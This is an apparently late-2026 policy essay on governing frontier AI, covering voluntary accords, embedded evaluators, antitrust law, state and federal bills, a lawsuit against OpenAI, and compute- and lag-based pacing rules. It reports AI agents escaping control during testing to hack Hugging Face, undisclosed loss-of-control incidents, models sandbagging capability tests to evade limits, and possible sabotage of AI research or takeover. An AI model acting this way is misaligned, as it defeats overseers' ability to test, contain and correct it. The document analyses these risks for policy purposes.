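On September 29, the companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which most people call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump published it on Truth Social, his social network. It is two pages long, including a page for the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump signed alongside Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign the accord, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

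Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

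The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would take the steps regardless.

The accord is thin compared with the 2023 template. It names no capability or incident that would require a company to stop, and it doesn't oblige a company that finds a problem to warn the others. Companies promise to have controls and fix any faults in them. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company that still has no outside auditor a year from now would not be late under its terms.

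The outside audit is the most useful part, but the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The strength of the board committee will also vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

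Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A public promise can have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers and has often done so over broken privacy promises. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. The promise is also so general that it would be hard to sue over.

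Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is friendlier. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he calls the framework in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though he grants that it leaves other questions unanswered. The framework did get Meta and xAI to accept outside audits in principle, and it gives critics a signed text to hold the companies to. But the signatories don't seem to agree on what they are trying to do. Huang told reporters that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," which would mean there is no reason to slow down. Amodei, who also signed, thinks there is an urgent reason to slow down.

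### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in companies the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. With employee-like access, these evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. An ordinary auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord's third layer but miss much of this.

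With access like that, an evaluator should be able to confirm fairly easily that a large training run has not started, since it would occupy many chips for weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to check because the company may keep using the new model for other purposes during the wait, so the evaluator has to look at what staff are using it for. It is harder still to judge whether managers took a worrying test result seriously. An evaluator who reads the internal discussion can form a view, but another might reasonably disagree.

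Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR and similar organizations lack, yet they can still fail. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Federal Reserve supervisors had spotted weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Evaluators who are there only with the company's consent have less leverage, and they may soften their findings if the company can end the arrangement.

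Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, but publishing their findings will be difficult, as the company's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. A company can reasonably keep its research methods from competitors, but those competitors need some information to decide whether to keep their side of an agreement. An evaluator could publish a verdict, such as "the company kept its commitment this quarter", and keep the methods secret. Other companies would then have to trust the evaluator, which is easier if the same organization works inside all of them, an arrangement very close to the mutual auditor of 2023.

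### The problem with competition law

In most industries, prosecutors would treat an agreement between competitors to delay better products as a cartel. If the leading AI companies agreed not to release stronger models before June, customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies could spend less on research without losing ground to one another.

The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies would argue that a safety pause belongs in the second group, but a plaintiff could describe it as a limit on output. Executives can go to prison for criminal violations, and private plaintiffs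 can claim triple damages.

Good intentions don't exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to stop racing by saying that racing is dangerous would seem to be making a similar argument.

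The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, so the rules on agreements between competitors don't apply. Sharing test methods or reporting incidents is usually easier to defend than setting a common release date. The White House accord probably avoids most of the risk because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination most important for pacing is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

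As a partial remedy for the antitrust risk, *Coordinated Pausing* suggests routing the notices through a third party. An auditor that tells every developer about a failed test is sharing a fact, and each developer can then decide for itself how to respond. But courts have found illegal agreements among competitors who coordinated through an intermediary, and a contract that obliges every developer to pause is an agreement regardless of who sends the notices.

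Governments can offer companies more protection from antitrust claims. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, though this doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it to restrain AI development would stretch the law's purpose, because Congress wrote it mainly to increase production. A specific exemption from Congress would be much safer, and a law ordering every company to pause would be safer still, because each would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with its rivals. Neither would resolve the legal risk in Europe, which has its own competition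 law.

### Whether the industry should police itself

These agreements raise concerns under competition law similar to Karpf's objection that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it. A pause preserves the leader's advantage. Leading companies can also write standards that they already meet but that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, but outsiders may be unable to tell a rule that improves safety from one that protects the leader, and the companies themselves would choose between them.

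The main argument for starting with voluntary agreements is that they can take effect sooner than legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the principles a House task force had drawn up for AI were already "rendered obsolete" by technological progress. Lawmakers can also learn from voluntary practice what works. A law that immediately required embedded evaluators everywhere would need people who know how to do the job, and hardly anyone has done it yet.

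Whether a voluntary accord leads to anything firmer depends on how politicians treat it. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Someone who shares Sacks's view would see the accord as a reason not to legislate.

The best evidence for Karpf's side came on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Three of the accord's four layers operate inside the company, where executives could dismiss warnings again.

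## Enforcement by governments

A government can fine a developer or order it to stop, even if its executives have dismissed every warning. It can also bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. In the version of the worked game where the shared order is worth 0.5, each side gains 0.05 by rushing while its rival slows. A law removes that incentive if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds 0.05. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 0.10.

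### Tools from disclosure to shutdown

Governments have five main tools, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Tool | What the developer must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy and report serious incidents | A regulator, with help from journalists and whistleblowers | A fine for silence or false statements |
| Risk assessment and audit | Test its models, record the risks and let outsiders inspect the work | Private auditors or government evaluators | A fine or an order to fix the fault |
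| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause | A court, after the harm | Damages, and sometimes a court order |
| Prior approval | Show that a model meets a standard before training or releasing it | A regulator | Penalties for going ahead without approval |
| Power to stop | Halt a model or project when ordered to | The agency that gave the order | Heavy fines or prosecution |

Disclosure rules give customers and lawmakers information they can act on, but do not limit what a company may build. A duty to assess risks adds some work and delay. However, a company could find a grave risk, describe it accurately and carry on, unless the law also sets a safety standard the model has to meet.

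Liability makes careless development more expensive without requiring the government to decide in advance which models are safe. It works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a survivable disaster could cost more than the company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to prevent such damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

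Prior approval requires the developer to show that a model is safe, whereas an emergency power requires the government to show that it is dangerous. The difference matters most when evaluators can't tell, because the model then waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under an emergency power. A regulator can require approval before release or before training. Approval before training also covers the period when only the company's staff can use the model, but the regulator has to judge something that doesn't exist yet.

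Ordering a shutdown can be the fastest form of government enforcement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power is useful only if the department learns of the emergency in time. The company could also still train its next model, unless the order covered training too.

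### The EU, California and New York laws

Three laws show how far governments had gone by December 2026:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 operations of training compute | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies that also have over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California's |
| Start date | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
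| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to block a model | Yes, within the EU | No | No |

Under the EU act, developers of all general-purpose models have some duties, such as documenting the models and summarizing their training data. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks. They must also test these models, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

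These powers apply only within the EU, so a company could sell a model elsewhere and keep training its successor. The act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble says the duties shouldn't apply to models a company uses for purely internal work, with some exceptions. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use it.

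SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also regularly send the Office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, about what a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes.

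One provision of SB 53 could slow a large developer down by making it illegal for the developer to violate its own framework. A company that promised to pause at some threshold and then carried on could face a fine. But the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even discourage firm promises, because breaking them could lead to a fine.

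New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law closely. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

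Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument against writing technical requirements into statutes, but a weaker one against giving a regulator the power to refuse approval, since the regulator could update its standards as the technology changed.

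Only the EU's requirement that developers reduce systemic risks and the Commission's powers over the European market can directly delay a model from a developer that has made no promises. The California and New York laws let such a developer set its own pace.

The thresholds also have gaps. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that a revenue test in a June House draft would exempt Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded lab with no revenue, from the heavier duties. California's revenue test has the same weakness. Fixed compute thresholds, like caps on chips, become less effective as algorithms improve. A model that needs 10^26 operations today could need a tenth of that in 8 to 27 months, depending on the pace of improvement.

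### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law, but by early December it had three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in these ways:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
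|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No binding federal safety standards | A license for each advanced model before release | Federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Evaluators | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
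| Limits on capability growth | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator can require them |

MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, which needs approval before it can release anything. But the SAFE AI Act covers more of what happens inside a company, because government evaluators would test models before both internal and external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

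The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill on January 3, 2027, the first day of its new session, those measures would start in July 2028. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has signed on to the draft, and the other two bills have no Republican sponsor.

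A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It would measure the resulting acceleration in AI development but not restrain it. The White House has also gone beyond the voluntary accord it brokered in September. Its "SI Force" set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

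### Amodei's principles and the charge of capture

The outline for legislation that Amodei published in November has five principles:

1. risk assessment requirements
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI

The outline includes both a government power to block risky training and the 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. It comes closest to the SAFE AI Act on evaluators and speed limits. A power over training would go further than a rule about releases, because a company would have to satisfy the government before it had a finished model to use or sell.

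Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Licensing could keep competitors out of AI, because a new company would have to pay for evaluations before it had sold anything.

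A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gave critics a different reason to suspect the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of a leak to Politico, says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

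Those figures also appear in SB 53 and in the July text of the FRONTIER Act (2026), where they help define the catastrophic risks that developers must manage. Anthropic's draft uses them as the threshold for blocking a model and adds the word "imminent", so a model that might lead to a disaster in a year would probably not meet it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it would be with no new law. Anthropic replied that the proposals were sensible and that it had been advocating them since June.

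Sacks and Hashim both suspect a company of writing rules to suit itself, but they worry about opposite results. Sacks's complaint best fits licensing costs that keep out newcomers, while Hashim's best fits a weak federal law that replaces stronger laws. Amodei's November outline asks for more government power than the October draft did, so the best test of their suspicion is which version Anthropic supports once Congress starts bargaining.

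### States against Washington

Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. A president can't do this alone, although Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The case for preemption is that companies would face one set of rules instead of up to 50, and that a national government is better placed to deal with national security threats.

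Federal proposals in 2026 repeatedly included preemption of state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, included a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws.

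The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, shows how preempting state laws can leave a gap in oversight. The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) objected that the bill would immediately and permanently override state laws, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, ARI and many other groups asked for mandatory standards set by the government, with states free to go further.

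None of the three bills on offer in December overrides stronger state laws, so California could go further. Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would allow, but not require, a federal agency to impose something similar. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the California proposals if Congress took it up again.

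### California v. OpenAI

California has also gone to court over harm that has already happened. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which about 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

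The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, OpenAI's foundation and its main company.

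If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. In a case over pelvic implants, California courts counted hundreds of thousands of deceptive communications and made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million.

The court orders Bonta is asking for could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or monitor its agents better, and OpenAI might have to delay some work until it complied. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and a final ruling could take years. This kind of enforcement suits harms like the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim survived and investigators could reconstruct.

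### Approving without building

Carlsmith's proposal for neutral certification resembles the way governments regulate aircraft and medicines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves manufacturers to design planes, but they must show by analysis and testing that their designs meet published standards. For failures that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise leaves companies to develop drugs. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must submit its plans and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. It then needs approval, based on the trial results, to sell the drug.

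Under this approach, the company pays to produce the evidence, and the regulator needs enough expertise to find its flaws. The FDA's two stages would suit AI well, with one approval before staff start using a powerful model and another before the public does. But while aviation engineers can calculate failure rates from decades of data on parts that behave predictably, nobody can yet calculate the chance that a new AI model will escape its developer's control. An AI regulator would therefore have to accept weaker arguments or approve very little.

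A regulator without enough experts ends up relying on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency did not fully understand how the plane's new flight-control software worked. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a federal approval requirement for AI would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. It also says that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. The SAFE AI Act relies on government assessment. Fees on developers could pay for the staff, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA, though an agency that depends on fees has some reason to keep the companies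 happy.

The objection developers raise most readily is that government review would be too slow. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and in that time an AI company may train several better models. Evaluators who already work inside a company could shorten the wait by collecting evidence during training. But restraint is meant to cause some delay, and a review that always finished before the company was ready to release a model would restrain it only by refusing approval.

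A government could also misuse the power to block models. It might demand political favors, punish a company whose chatbot criticized the president, or approve a friendly company's models with little scrutiny. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An official with licensing power could threaten a company's whole business. Published standards, written reasons and quick appeals to a court would help prevent abuse. So would a narrow trigger like the one in Anthropic's draft, but a government that must prove imminent danger will often be unable to stop a model whose danger is uncertain. People who fear abuse of power more than reckless development will prefer the narrow trigger to licensing.

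Most of these rules still focus on release, although a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. MONITOR's license would come too late to affect that work, and SB 53 requires only summaries of the risks. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of that work by requiring tests before internal use. Even those tests might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke out. A law that requires more testing of dangerous models therefore also needs rules for containing them during the tests.

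## Ways to set a speed limit on AI progress

A law that slows development itself, instead of only screening finished models, has to specify something that companies can limit and inspectors can check. Capability is hard to use for this because it can't be measured directly. A regulator has to limit the inputs to AI development, restrict how companies use their models, or act on test scores and expert judgments. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

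The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes four rules: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would adopt them roughly in that order, from simplest to hardest, but would choose between the compute shares and the ban on recent models. It is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members disagreed about whether to start sooner, but all wanted to try moderate versions immediately.

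### Capability indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. A law could bar companies from using any model above a certain score for AI research, or it could tighten other rules as scores rise. Either way, auditors would have to test unreleased models, because companies use them to build the next generation.

A company that expects a high score to slow it down has a reason to make its models underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's work for signs of sandbagging. Keeping some test questions private would also help.

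Even an honest company's models can be hard to score. Benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and a general index may miss the ability that matters most here, AI research. Companies' own thresholds for that ability are loosely worded. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it. An index is therefore safer for adjusting other rules than as a hard limit. An error of a few points would then change a compute share slightly, instead of deciding whether a company may use its best model.

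### Caps on training compute

Compute is much easier to count. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes the physicist Anthony Aguirre's plan to prevent superintelligence, which includes two caps on compute. No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 operations in total, ten times California's threshold, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. Roughly 100,000 H100 chips at full speed would reach the second cap, and they would take about four months to reach the first.

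Companies would begin by reporting good-faith estimates of their compute use every quarter. Later, security features in the chips would produce cryptographic proof of how much compute went into each output. Chips could also require a new license after every small amount of computing, so that a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next license. Aguirre thinks enforcement would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because so few make the hardware.

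A compute cap has no effect until developers reach it. It then slows them sharply, but the effect weakens as algorithms improve. A fixed cap can also go out of date before it takes effect. In *What's in a Pause?*, Davidmanheim (2023) called for laws that, from 2025, would ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. GPT-4 was the strongest public model at the time, but it is now far behind the frontier. Davidmanheim also warned in the post that technology would quickly outpace any fixed policy.

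Developers could also try to split up the work, for example through distillation, so the accounting rules have to specify whose compute counts. Even with perfect accounting, compute would be only a rough measure of danger. Aguirre calls it "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk."

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre's other limit is on the kind of system a company builds. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines full AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a very capable chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but passive.

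Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The most capable systems would also need a license, and before building them, developers would have to guarantee that they would be safe and controllable. As long as nobody can give such a guarantee, the license requirement would in effect ban these systems.

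Regulators and courts would have to judge each system, because there is no agreed scale for autonomy or generality. A developer could sell a passive model that customers turn into an agent with a little extra software. The rule would leave narrow tools alone and slow development most as systems approached the forbidden combination. Leading AI agents may already be close to it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broad skills and acted without instructions, so a strict version of the rule would probably restrict products that companies already sell.

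### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He sees AI's role in building better AI as a spectrum, from routine help with code to models that design their successors without any human involvement. The wait is meant to keep companies away from the fully automated end. An agency could lengthen it substantially.

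Evaluators inside a company could check this from its records of which model did which work. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the weak point, because a company could make many small upgrades, none of them large enough to start a new wait.

Lifland generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements. The median delay was about 2 months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two.

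The AI Futures Project would require a longer lag, letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. To estimate the effect of a longer lag, suppose that AI does all the research and that progress is proportional to the ability of the model doing it. Without a lag, ability then grows exponentially at some rate *k*. If researchers must use a model that is *L* months old, growth slows to a rate *r* that satisfies *r* = *k* × e^(−*rL*), because the older model is only e^(−*rL*) times as capable as the newest one. The table shows how long each doubling of ability takes.

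| Lag | If ability would otherwise double every 6 months | If it would otherwise double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 6 months | 9.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 9 months | 10.7 months | 5.8 months |

A nine-month lag makes each doubling take nearly three times as long when progress is fast, but less than twice as long when it is slow. In reality, people and growing compute also contribute to progress, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But they show why the AI Futures Project expects a lag to matter most in a fast and dangerous takeoff. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

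The nine-month rule has two other advantages. It postpones the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, so outsiders would see what AI can do before it starts speeding up work on the next model.

Auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research. Any exception for safety work or testing would give companies a reason to relabel other work to qualify. A company could also keep improving an old model while claiming its original date, unless the date resets whenever the weights change. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports a California bill that would reset the date in this way.

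### Pauses and compute shares

The simplest way to enforce a pause is to let companies use their compute only to serve outside customers and make them leave the rest idle. Auditors would then only have to look for chips that were training or improving a model. A pause has its full effect immediately, which is why the AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Companies could partly get around it by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

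A pause also doesn't remove all the danger. It stops the risk of training a stronger model, but the risk of having a model in use keeps accumulating every month (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). If all the compute goes to customers during a pause, safety research stops too, so Gan also considers a pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety.

The next option would let some development continue by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. This would be a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than paying customers.

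Auditors with access to internal systems would check the shares. The most obvious way to cheat is to outsource research. For example, a friendly company could use a developer's model to generate training data and then sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute, making 10% in all. In Gan's model, capability research normally gets 50%, and its speed varies with the square root of its compute, so cutting its share to 10% initially slows it to about 45% of its normal speed. But total compute doubles every six months in the model, so after about 14 months the 10% share is as much compute as the 50% share was at the start.

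A weakness of limiting AI research to a fixed percentage of compute is that it gains most of its extra time early, at fairly low levels of capability. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late, when the risks are higher and better AI could help with safety research. One remedy is to cap the absolute amount of compute instead of the share. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests allowing AI research no more than 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026.

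In November the AI Futures Project published a more detailed version of the compute-share proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027, which Larsen and Dean roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies would log every job on their chips, and AI systems and people would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classified as not improving capabilities. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

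### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research. Much work counts as both safety and capability research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to paying customers. The company also knows far more about its own projects than any regulator does, so it would usually have the advantage in a dispute over how to classify them.

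The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids most of that argument by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their safety compute. An auditor then mainly has to check whether the code and results are public, without judging what the research was for. Publication also gives companies less reason to cheat, because a company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would fund all the research and then have to share the method with its competitors.

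However, publication can make the research worse, because companies don't want to reveal how their best models work and might run safety experiments on older or simpler ones. The results may not apply to frontier models. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, but never for progress on capabilities. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it, and raise the share to 25% once the rules seemed to work. Even with publication, a company could meet its quota with trivial experiments that look useful, though outsiders could at least read them and complain.

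### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's last option limits danger directly, while the earlier rules limit proxies for it. Several outside organizations with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require each company to keep its average below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

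If three companies each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 18 months, there are 54 chances for one to happen. The probability of avoiding it every time is 0.99^54, or about 58%, which leaves a cumulative risk of about 42%, close to the group's illustrative target of 40%. Averaged over the hours in a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times the one-in-a-billion hourly limit for aircraft, and the accident would affect everyone instead of one plane.

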